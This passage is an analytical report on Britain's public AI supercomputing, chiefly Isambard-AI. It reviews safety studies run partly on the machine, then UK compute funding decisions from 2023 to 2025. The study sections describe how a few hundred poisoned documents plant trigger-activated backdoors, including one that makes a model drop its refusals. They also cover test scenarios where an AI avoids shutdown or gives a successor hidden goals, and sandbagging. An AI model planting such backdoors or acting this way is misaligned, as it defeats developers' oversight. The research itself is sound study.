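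Confidentiality is a second reason. A good test of whether a model can help with bioweapons contains questions, and sometimes answers, that nobody should publish. On a public machine, AISI can put them to an open model without showing them to a company, though testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to servers outside AISI's control. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on Isambard-AI's login and security systems, lists support for AISI's mission among the machine's design requirements, which brings extra rules on access and cybersecurity. But the machine is meant only for "Official" work, the lowest of the government's three security classifications, so work with secret intelligence has to go elsewhere.

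Public computing can also support research that companies neglect. Africa and Mani suspect that frontier developers already see the side effects of consistency training in their internal tests. If so, the companies had not disclosed something that everyone who trains models would want to know. The *Deep Ignorance* team studied how to make open-weight models resistant to tampering, which a company that keeps its models closed has little commercial reason to do. Companies do not neglect all such work, though. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, released Petri, the open-source tool on which AISI built its 2026 alignment evaluation.

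Sceptics answer that all of this could run on rented machines. Their best example is *Deep Ignorance*, a pretraining study with AISI's participation for which the researchers rented the computing under contract. Heim and Anderljung asked in 2022 whether money would serve academics better than a supercomputer. Olson cites a survey from May 2026 in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access. That shows a need for computing, but the comparison is with having no computing. Researchers given cloud credits of the same value might have managed just as well.

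Price is a better argument for ownership. If Isambard-AI stays as busy as it has been, £1.40 a GPU-hour is cheap, and a fixed stock of GPUs protects researchers if cloud prices rise or suppliers favour bigger customers. The saving disappears if the machine stands idle or arrives a year late, as this one did. A safety team with a deadline may be better off paying more for a GPU now than waiting until next summer for a free one.

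The harder objection is that lack of access to models, rather than lack of computing, holds back the evaluation of frontier systems. This is true of AISI's tests of closed models, as the missing GPT-5 reasoning illustrates. Defenders can reply that access and computing make each other more valuable, since AISI would need a large and secure machine if a company lent it a model's parameters. Isambard-AI could be that machine, but the AIRR's budget includes no means of making a company lend them.

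## Two safety experiments on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects in its first year, and the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) presents ten of them. Two are about AI safety. In one, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how easily an attacker can plant a hidden fault in a language model. In the other, Geodesic Research worked with AISI to find out whether training a model on text about dangerous AI makes it more dangerous.

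Both studies concern the text used in pretraining, so the teams mainly needed GPU-hours. Geodesic relied heavily on public machines for them. The poisoning study's best-known result probably did not come from Isambard-AI.

### Poisoning a model's training text

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. An attacker can create a backdoor by "poisoning" the training text, which means adding documents that teach the model to connect the trigger with the behaviour. AI companies collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

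How worrying this is depends on how many documents the attacker needs. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, attacks would get harder as models grew, because companies train larger models on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the kind used in the new study.

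Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

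The backdoor was meant to make the model write harmless gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic said in its announcement that the team chose this behaviour partly because they could check for it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for instance, can only be measured reliably after further training. To test for gibberish, the team gave each model 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, and a rise of 50 was enough for the text to be visibly damaged.

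With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only about one in every 620,000 of its training tokens. If anything, the attack had the least effect on the smallest model, whose perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger ones.

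One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Batching also mattered. A model reads its text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When the team packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed to see more of them before the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, however much clean text comes in between, but they leave this for others to test.

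They checked the result in two other settings. To avoid a full pretraining run, they resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved throughout its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

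The team also tested the attack in fine-tuning, this time planting a dangerous behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API.

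### How much the poisoning result shows

A 13-billion-parameter model is far smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times as large. The model was also trained on a modest amount of text by current standards, at 20 tokens per parameter, which is less than half as much text in total as Geodesic used for a model half the size. The attack still worked when the team doubled the training text for the two smallest models, which is some evidence that more text does not prevent it.

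It is less clear that an attacker could plant something worse than gibberish during pretraining. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to insert backdoors that produce flawed code or get round a model's safeguards. Before releasing a model, companies also put it through post-training, the later stages that turn it into a helpful and safe assistant. The pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training in the team's small test, but other researchers have found that backdoors inserted during fine-tuning do survive in larger models.

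Anthropic also argued that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the text and the finished model. The attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into a company's training data, and someone who could guarantee one web page could make that page longer. A filter that removes unreadable pages would probably have caught most of the documents in this experiment. A real attacker would want text that looks ordinary, and the study did not test how much of that would be needed.

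The result still means that defenders have to look for much smaller attacks. A company that would notice 155,000 suspicious documents in its data may well miss 250.

### Which poisoning runs used Isambard-AI

The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 2.0 × 10^22 FLOPs for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, that is about 14,000 GPU-hours. The true figure could be higher. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the Geodesic study, reports around 20,000 H100-hours for a run that needed only slightly more arithmetic, and at that speed the largest model would have taken about 18,000 GPU-hours. Either figure is about three hours on the whole of Isambard-AI, at a public cost of £20,000 to £25,000.

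The team trained nine models of that size, which account for nearly three quarters of the arithmetic in the main experiment. All 72 models together would have taken between 175,000 and 220,000 GPU-hours. The complete Isambard-AI could supply that in less than two days. The 160 GPUs that were open to users until the summer of 2025 would have needed between 45 and 60 days with no other users. In the first half of that year, all their users together got fewer GPU-hours than the 72 models would have taken. The main system opened for research in August, two months before the paper came out. The team could have done the pretraining in those two months, but it would have been rushed.

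The paper's list of contributions suggests that the main pretraining experiments didn't run on Isambard-AI. Javier Rando designed and ran them with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones, all three of whom were at Anthropic. Alexandra Souly of AISI ran most of the remaining experiments. The team acknowledges using Baskerville, the public machine in Birmingham, to train and evaluate the Pythia models. It also thanks Isambard-AI's staff and acknowledges the use of the machine, but does not specify which experiments ran there.

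Anthropic therefore most likely trained the 72 models on computers it owned or rented. The most likely use of Isambard-AI was fine-tuning Llama, perhaps along with some experiments from the appendices. Each job was small. Even if all 100,000 clean examples had been 1,000 tokens long, a fine-tuning run would have taken under four GPU-hours.

The University of Bristol writes that the "study using Isambard-AI" found that a model's size barely mattered. This is true of the study as a whole, but a reader would naturally conclude that the supercomputer had trained the models in question, which the paper does not support. The AI Security Institute's own announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, does not mention a supercomputer.

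Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI ran the early experiments that gave the team its main hypothesis, possibly on Isambard-AI or Baskerville. If so, the idea came from research on publicly funded computers, and a private company then paid for the expensive test. The fine-tuning experiments also showed that a small number of examples could plant a dangerous behaviour in a model, which Anthropic's part of the work did not show.

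### Does writing about AI shape how AI behaves?

Language models are pretrained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about how a model might deceive its developers. Some safety researchers worry that this text is self-fulfilling. If most of the AIs described in a model's training data lie and seize power, the model might learn that AIs behave this way, and do the same once it is told that it is an AI.

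Tice and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety, and had it write 4,174 test questions based on the risks discussed there. Each question describes a situation and offers two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned. The misaligned action always has some appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down. One question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own goals.

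The team then used other language models to write the synthetic text, producing thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations for each of 2,671 questions. Some documents showed the AI doing the right thing, others showed it misbehaving, and both kinds explained why it had not taken the other course. The almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens in total, took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters, stories and film plots. The team produced no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from the textbooks, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the models had not read about.

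The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better or longer documents in a late stage of pretraining called midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human intelligences, about 9% of the total, and repeated some of the remaining documents to replace them. Two more models were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents were about AIs that misbehave for one model and AIs that behave well for the other.

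The team put each question to the models in eight slightly different formats, with the answers in both orders, and told the models that they were AI assistants. These are the percentages of misaligned answers before any post-training:

| What the model read | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions with none |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
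| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the documents did not cover. They worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the documents show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, a choice that a model trained on no text about AI has never encountered.

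The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Picking answers at random would give 50%, so the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs did no worse than chance. On the questions without matching documents, the extra training made no difference. The fall from 45% to 31% when the team removed discussion of AI is better evidence that such text matters, but it does not show whether frightening stories or AI text in general are responsible.

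### After post-training, and the 0.1%

AI companies usually train a model further after pretraining before they release it, so the team gave all four models the same post-training. They trained each model twice on 2.15 million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues also tested adding an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. With that instruction, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the one also trained on text about well-behaved AIs still did better, choosing it 9% of the time.

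The harm from bad examples did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs gave fewer misaligned answers than the one that had read ordinary text. The team suggests that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. The University of Bristol's account, in which bad role models "did indeed produce misaligned behaviours like deception and power-seeking", leaves out this reversal. It also makes the results sound more dramatic than they were, because the models chose between written answers and did not deceive anyone or seek power.

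The university also reports that "just 0.1%" of positive synthetic text was enough for a strong effect. That figure is correct as a share of all the pretraining text, but the team added the synthetic documents only near the end, in a higher concentration. They used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text. In one version of the experiment, they spread it through midtraining, where it made up about 1% of the text. In another, they added a short final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

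The final-stage version did nearly as well as the one with ten times as much synthetic text spread over all of pretraining. After post-training, 15.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 13.2% for the other version. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for AI companies, because they could add such a stage to a model they have already trained. But bad examples also had a stronger effect when they came late, and in some of those versions the harm outlasted post-training.

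However, on seven general tests of ability, the models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored between two and four percentage points lower on average than the model trained on ordinary text, which averaged 49%. The model given the documents throughout pretraining dropped 11 points on each of two tests, one of easy science questions and one of physical common sense, but most of that loss disappeared when the documents came only at the end. Tice and colleagues describe the loss in ability as minimal, which seems fair for the models given the documents late but a little generous for the one given them throughout.

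### Objections to the Geodesic study

A model that answers multiple-choice questions well may not behave well. The synthetic documents showed AIs in situations much like those in the test, so the models may have learned to recognise the kind of answer that a well-behaved AI gives in print. The result for the textbook questions partly addresses this concern, because no synthetic documents were written for those questions. But Claude had written them too, in the same style and with the same pair of choices. Tice and colleagues accept that a more realistic test would have the model work through a long task with tools, but say that models of this size are not capable enough. They chose to use their computing on several small models so that they could compare more kinds of text.

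The post-training also differed from a leading company's. It left out the reinforcement learning now common at such companies, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards for some of them. Its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, while the test questions were about AIs that deceive people or resist control. A company that post-trained its model directly on problems like those in the test might get the same improvement without changing the pretraining text. The team admits that this mismatch makes it hard to compare the two approaches. It claims that better pretraining text adds to post-training, but the evidence supports this only for the post-training it used.

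They also trained each main model only once. The eight question formats show how much the answers depend on wording, but not how much they depend on chance in training. This hardly matters for the drop from 45% to 9%, but a six-point difference, like the one between models trained on ordinary text and those trained on text about misbehaving AIs, could easily be chance. Tice and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat the runs, and cite other research in which repeated runs gave similar results. Souly and colleagues, who had a company's resources, trained each of their combinations three times.

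And the method did not protect against everything. Reading about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment after later training on bad examples.

According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has used Geodesic's synthetic documents in its own experiments, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published work on similar methods in spring 2026.

### The September 2026 follow-up

Geodesic's next paper was about emergent misalignment in much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues tried an invented-word method, which worked reliably at only one model size. The simpler method of telling the model during training to give bad advice generally worked as well or better.

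The simpler method did worse in one experiment, in which the team used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving dangerous advice. Without any protection, the models became misaligned almost all the time. Models that had read a broad mixture of documents about the invented word showed almost no misalignment in any repeat when the word was absent. With the simpler method, the bad behaviour appeared without the word in at least one repeat. But when the team also rewarded the models for following formatting instructions, the simpler method again did better.

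Adding more documents helped up to 300 million tokens and then started to hurt. The model gave risky advice 26% of the time with 300 million tokens and 38% of the time with 1.8 billion. In another test, the documents described an AI that steers every conversation to baking when it sees the invented word. These documents contained nothing about safety, yet models trained on them also became less misaligned than models with no such preparation, though the improvement was smaller than with the documents about unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not know what mechanism produces these effects.

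So the follow-up gives only limited support to the idea that training a model on the right text makes it safe. Text from late in pretraining clearly changes what a model learns afterwards, in models many times larger than those in the first study. But the effect depended on details the team had to find by trial and error, and a safety method that needs retuning for every new model is hard to rely on. To find this out, the team had to repeatedly train models with over a hundred billion parameters, which it says it could do only because AISI granted it time on Isambard-AI.

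### Counting the safety papers

As of 6 December 2026, at least four AI safety papers on the preprint site arXiv thanked Isambard-AI, or the Bristol centre that runs it, for computing time: the poisoning study, Geodesic's two papers, and Africa and Mani's study of consistency training. The count covers papers mainly about the dangerous or unwanted behaviour of general-purpose AI models. It excludes *Deep Ignorance*, which thanks the partners behind an earlier Isambard machine, and *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), which thanks Isambard-AI but deals with a specialised medical technology.

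The true number is certainly higher. Five searches for acknowledgements on the site found Geodesic's September paper but missed its earlier paper and the poisoning study, which turned up in the university's list of projects. Since the searches missed two well-publicised papers, they will have missed obscure ones too. Researchers also word their acknowledgements differently or forget to include them.

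The draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026) lists talks on other safety research. Jason Gwartz of AISI was due to discuss recent papers "powered by Isambard AI". According to his summary, AISI has used the machine since the first pilots as a "critical part" of its safety research, for everything from daily coding to large training jobs. Sid Black, also of AISI, was due to speak about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. In a contest between researchers who hid the behaviour and researchers who looked for it, Black's team tried ten detection methods and found none reliable. The better methods needed deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. A group at King's College London was to present work on how hundreds of AI agents behave when their interests conflict.

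All four papers in the count have an author from AISI, and one AISI researcher, David Africa, worked on three of them. That fits ministers' promise of priority access for the government's own team, but it is much weaker evidence that the AIRR helps safety researchers who have no connection with AISI. Papers with an AISI author may be easier to find, and others do use the machine, including the King's College group. But Geodesic, the outside group that has produced the most with its computing time, got much of that time from AISI.

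### What the teams could have done without public compute

The poisoning study would probably have reached its main conclusion without Isambard-AI. Anthropic had the computers to train the 72 models and apparently trained them itself. AISI could have rented GPUs cheaply for the fine-tuning, and the Pythia experiments ran on Baskerville, which is public but not part of the AIRR. AISI would have lost some convenience and perhaps some of the early experiments that led to the idea.

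Public computing could have made a larger difference if AISI had wanted to run the experiment alone. In early 2025 it would have needed every available GPU in Bristol for about two months. Since the main system opened, the same experiment would take around half a per cent of the machine's yearly capacity. AISI could now repeat it, or test a more dangerous backdoor, without a company's help. That would be valuable if a company might prefer not to publish the finding, though Anthropic helped to publish this one.

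Geodesic had no such partner. Its first study required at least three complete pretraining runs, or about 60,000 GPU-hours, which cost the public about £84,000 at Isambard-AI's estimated rate. Geodesic avoided a fourth run by starting its ordinary-text model from one that the *Deep Ignorance* team had already trained on rented machines. Tice and colleagues credit Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol centre with making the research possible, so Isambard-AI may not have supplied all the hours.

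A group without a supercomputer could have made one of the study's discoveries. The version that added synthetic text in a short final stage used only a billion extra tokens, which takes 30 to 40 GPU-hours on a model of that size. Post-training would bring the total to perhaps 200 GPU-hours, or a day or two on a university server with eight H100s, starting from a model that somebody else had published. But the group could not have compared this version with models trained on the documents from the beginning, or with models trained on little text about AI. Those comparisons take full pretraining runs, and they are how Geodesic knows that adding the documents at the end works nearly as well as including them from the start.

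The follow-up would have been the hardest to do without help because its models were large and the team trained them many times.

In an application for bridge funding on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Geodesic Research said it had about $500,000 worth of H100 computing from AISI for the first three months of 2026 and had raised about $335,000 in cash over the previous year. At $2 to $3 a GPU-hour, the computing would cover eight to twelve pretraining runs like those in its first study. Without it, the group would have had to raise two and a half times as much money or study something cheaper. The allocation gave three researchers more GPU-hours than they could easily use. "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck," the group wrote, and asked for $450,000 to pay salaries for six months.

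## The £500 million promised in 2023 and withdrawn in 2024

On 22 November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised another £500 million for AI computing, more than the first phase of the AIRR had cost. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew it, along with £800 million for the exascale computer in Edinburgh. Labour ministers said the money had never existed, the Conservatives denied this, and the two parties were still arguing about it in May 2025.

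### What the £500 million was for

Hunt made the promise in the UK government's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023), the Treasury's second big announcement of the year on tax and spending. Ministers would invest the money "over the next two financial years", 2024-25 and 2025-26. Researchers and smaller companies would use the new computers to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks.

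DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) describes the £500 million as part of an expansion of the AIRR. It mentions climate research, new drugs and help for AI start-ups, but does not specify a machine, a site or a number of GPUs. BBC News' *£500m for AI 'innovation centres' announced by chancellor* reported that Hunt spoke of more "innovation centres" to follow "the success of the supercomputing centres in Edinburgh and Bristol", though Bristol would not switch on its first 168 GPUs for another four months.

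Isambard-AI's grant came to about £41,000 per GPU. At that rate, £500 million would have bought around 12,000 more GPUs, giving the AIRR nearly three times as many in total as it got from Isambard-AI and Dawn. The plan had moved slightly beyond the speech by January 2024, when UKRI was looking for sites for "the next wave" of machines.

The government said almost nothing about safety when it justified the £500 million. The Autumn Statement covers the summit and the new AI Safety Institute in one paragraph and computing in the next, which is about research and growth. A closing sentence on both subjects refers to the "development and testing of advanced AI models". DSIT did not mention safety in its passage on the £500 million, although three weeks earlier it had begun its announcement of the first £300 million with the safety of advanced AI. If the summit had convinced ministers that safety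 research needed public supercomputers, this was an obvious place to repeat the argument.

### A total of "more than £1.5 billion"

The Treasury claimed that the new promise brought planned investment in compute to more than £1.5 billion. This total suggests that the extra £200 million for the AIRR announced at the summit was new money rather than part of the £900 million announced in March 2023. The £900 million and the new £500 million add up to only £1.4 billion, while including the £200 million brings the total to £1.6 billion.

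Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the increase in the AIRR's first phase was additional to the £900 million. The Autumn Statement lists "the Isambard supercomputer" among extra research spending for 2023-24, which the government said it could afford because of the terms it had negotiated for joining Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. And when Labour cancelled the exascale computer, its price was still £800 million, the same as in March 2023. If the AIRR's increase had come from the exascale budget, only £600 million would have been left. Andrew Griffith's answer of March 2024 seemed to place the whole £300 million inside the £900 million, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence, but on balance the increase was probably additional.

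### The August 2024 decision

Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 25 July Feryal Clark, a new minister at DSIT, told an MP who had asked for the Edinburgh timetable that the programme "remains subject to HMG business case approvals", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. About a week later the government dropped the programme. DSIT blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments", according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, and said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion without putting it in the department's budget. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had said that same week that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion shortfall in the public finances.

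Griffith, by then the shadow science secretary, replied that when the election was called, officials had been advising ministers that DSIT would probably underspend its budget for the year. He also defended his party's record on research and AI. In the statement the BBC quoted, he did not say that the Treasury had allocated the £1.3 billion.

Edinburgh University had the most to lose, having already spent £31 million on a new wing of its computing centre to house the machine. Its principal, Peter Mathieson, urgently sought a meeting with Peter Kyle, the science secretary, and DatacenterDynamics reported that the university would fight to get the money back. Times Higher Education compared the cancellation to HS2, the high-speed railway that the previous government had cut short after years of work. Coveney and Highfield (2024) asked for a long-term plan that would outlast changes of government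 in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, published in the same magazine.

People in the technology industry were about as unhappy. The entrepreneur Chris van der Kuyl called the decision "idiotic", and another founder, Barney Hussey-Yeo, warned that it would push entrepreneurs to the United States. Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on the panel that proposed both projects, was more diplomatic and asked ministers to come up with new proposals quickly.

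### Whether the money existed

British ministers can announce a project long before anyone can spend money on it. The Treasury must give the department a large enough budget, the department must set part of it aside for the project, and officials must normally approve a business case before anyone signs a large contract. A minister who calls money "committed" may be referring to any of these stages.

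A table in the Autumn Statement lists 67 decisions that changed government borrowing, with the cost of each in every year to 2028-29. None is for AI compute. A scheme to help small manufacturers use digital technology has its own line, at £10 million to £30 million a year, so the £500 million was not too small to list. One line combines "other previously announced increases to departmental spending", but it totals only £320 million over two years, and the £500 million was a new announcement.

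This is not conclusive, because the table shows only changes to the total, and DSIT could have paid for the computers from money it already had. Its capital budget, which covers research as well as buildings and equipment, was £13.8 billion for 2024-25, and half of the £500 million would have been less than 2% of that. But the other half was due in 2025-26. According to the same document, the Treasury would set budgets for the years after 2024-25 at the next Spending Review, which fixes each department's spending for several years. So DSIT had no budget for the second year that could have contained the money.

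The exascale project had been public for longer but was not much more certain. The Conservative government had said from the start that the project needed an approved business case. In April 2024, more than a year after the Budget, the minister Saqib Bhatti reported only "market engagement", meaning talks with possible suppliers (Parallel Parliament). A machine of this class takes about 18 months to build once the contract is signed, so the plan to open in 2025 was already close to impossible. That September, Clark said of the March 2023 announcement that "no new funding was allocated for it" (Parallel Parliament). She was defending her own government's decision, but her account fits Griffith's answer of March 2024, in which he confirmed a sum only for the AIRR.

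Kyle went further than Clark, telling the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November that the £1.3 billion was "unfunded, uncosted and without any allocated resource from Treasury" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He said nobody had been able to show him a piece of paper with DSIT's name at the top that confirmed the funding. As he saw it, he could take the money from the rest of his budget, find more, or carry on with the "smoke and mirrors" and talk about the projects as if they were going ahead. He resented having to apologise for promises another government had made.

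The documents support Labour on the narrow question of whether the Treasury had set the money aside. Neither project has a published budget line, and the £800 million computer had no approved business case. Griffith's point about the underspend does not change this, because even if DSIT had enough left over in 2024-25 to start on the £500 million, one year's surplus could not have paid for two multi-year projects.

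Kyle overstated the case, though, when he told the committee that he "did not cut anything, because the programme did not exist in the first place". The programme had a chosen site, a finished building and officials who were talking to suppliers. His complaint that Prime Ministers and Chancellors had announced programmes "verbally" does not apply to the £500 million either, which was published in the Autumn Statement and in a press release from his own department. By his own account, he also had alternatives. A week before the hearing, the Budget had raised DSIT's research funding by 8.5% in real terms, so the government had more money for research and chose to spend it on other things. It would be fairer to say that the Conservatives promised computers without setting aside the money, and that Labour then decided they were not worth funding that year.

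In May 2025 Kyle repeated in the Commons that the funding "never existed", and Conservative MPs again disagreed (Villegas, 2025, *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary*).

### What survived, and what AISI lost

The AIRR kept its £300 million first phase and both of its machines, though neither was fully open to researchers yet. The government told The Herald that this money had already been distributed and that the work would continue as planned. The loss of the £500 million may explain why Dawn's planned second phase did not arrive in 2024, but no official account makes the connection.

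Nobody seems to have defended or attacked the cut on safety grounds. DSIT cited the state of the public finances. Critics talked about scientific discovery, start-ups and competition with other countries, and Scottish politicians talked about Edinburgh. Yet people who cared about AI safety were close to the decision. A week earlier, DSIT had asked Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit, to write a plan for AI that would cover computing infrastructure.

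At the Lords hearing in November, Lord Wei asked Kyle about the cancelled supercomputer. Later, Lord Strasburger raised neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that people could lose control of AI. Kyle answered that AISI "is being invested in", and promised to make it an independent body in law and to require companies to submit their models for testing before release. Neither he nor Strasburger mentioned computing. Kyle evidently thought that AISI's future depended on its legal status and its access to companies' models, and he was largely right about tests of closed models.

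The cut left AISI with all the GPUs it was using, since its priority access covered Isambard-AI and Dawn, and both went ahead. But AISI lost the prospect of priority access to a much larger resource. The £1.5 billion of computing that it has advertised to recruits is the Autumn Statement's figure, and only about £300 million of that remained after August 2024. The figure became close to true again only with the new plans of 2025, and an applicant who read it in between would have greatly overestimated what the government was paying for.

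The loss would have mattered most for research in which AISI trains models itself. With another 12,000 GPUs in the AIRR, Africa and Mani, for example, could easily have repeated the experiments on their largest models, which they ran only once. But Bristol took 21 months from receiving its grant to launching Isambard-AI, and at that pace a computer ordered in the summer of 2024 would have opened in the spring of 2026.

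### Edinburgh's computer returns

At the end of May 2025, Edinburgh's Mark Parsons wrote in slides for a talk at the Foundation for Science and Technology that there was "currently no news" on the exascale project (Parsons, 2025). The government had extended the life of ARCHER2, the existing national machine, to November 2026. The United States already had three exascale computers, Germany was about to open one, and France was planning another. Parsons also pointed out that Finland had just received €612 million for a new system, although the British economy is 11 times the size of Finland's.

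The government restored the funding in June 2025, when the Spending Review provided up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK government's Compute Roadmap, published that July, included the machine in a programme of up to £2 billion, along with a much larger AIRR.

The new figure is only £50 million below the old one, but the plan is different. The cancelled machine was supposed to be the first phase of an exascale service, and the university had said it would be 50 times faster than any computer in Britain. Fifty times ARCHER2's speed is one exaFLOPS. Parsons said that the UK was not going to have an exascale system and would get the next national service instead, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Event summary*. The new machine is therefore a successor to ARCHER2 for scientists in general.

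The Edinburgh machine's budget is also more secure, because a Spending Review sets the departmental budgets that the Autumn Statement had left open. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), the £750 million is meant to cover construction, five years of operation and an allowance for unexpected costs. In April 2026 Narayan confirmed to Parliament that the machine was still part of the government's plans to 2030. By then it was behind schedule, which The Stack's *UK's new supercomputer is coming 13 months too late, NAO report* attributes to funding delays.

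## The 2025 growth plans and the twentyfold target

Five months after withdrawing the £500 million, the Labour government promised to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030 as part of a plan for economic growth. Matt Clifford wrote DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed it on 13 January. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published on 17 July, ministers committed over £1 billion to following Clifford's advice on the AIRR.

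### Clifford's advice on computing

Clifford sorted the computing that Britain would need by who controls it. Private companies would own most of it, in data centres on British soil. Agreements with friendly countries would supply more. The smallest share would be "sovereign" compute, which the public sector owns or allocates and which includes the AIRR. Clifford thought this share mattered because the government could direct it quickly to national priorities, give academics and start-ups access to train models, and use it to keep critical services running if the commercial market failed.

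Clifford recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold, starting within six months. At that size it could train several AI models a year. He also wanted a ten-year investment commitment and a range of hardware suppliers. He argued that spreading compute thinly would achieve little, so he proposed "AIRR programme directors" who could give large amounts of it to a few promising projects. His model was DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose managers have unusual freedom to choose what they fund.

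He described the twentyfold expansion as having to "run to stand still", which is optimistic on his own figures. In a footnote he assumed that AI's computing requirements would keep growing fourfold a year, which is twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. Elsewhere he expected the computing used for frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029. Salmon reports that Technopolis, a consultancy the government commissioned, has a lower forecast for AI computing as a whole, of about thirtyfold growth by 2031. If any of these forecasts is right, the AIRR will be further behind in 2030 than it was in 2025.

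Safety researchers who work with small models would still gain a lot. If a team trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter, as in the main poisoning experiment, the compute needed rises with the square of the model's size. A team with twenty times the compute could therefore train a model about four and a half times as large, so an experiment that stopped at 13 billion parameters could reach 58 billion with the same share of the machine.

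In their response to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers accepted the recommendations on the AIRR. They also promised to "now start delivery" of a new facility to double the AIRR's capacity, and to settle its site and suppliers in 2025.

### From safety to growth and sovereignty

In November 2023, DSIT began its announcement of the AIRR's larger budget with the safety of advanced AI models. Clifford never uses the word "safety" in his section on computing infrastructure. He discusses it in a section on regulation, where he recommends that the government support and expand AISI but does not mention its computers. In the foreword, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that Britain should lead the world in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety".

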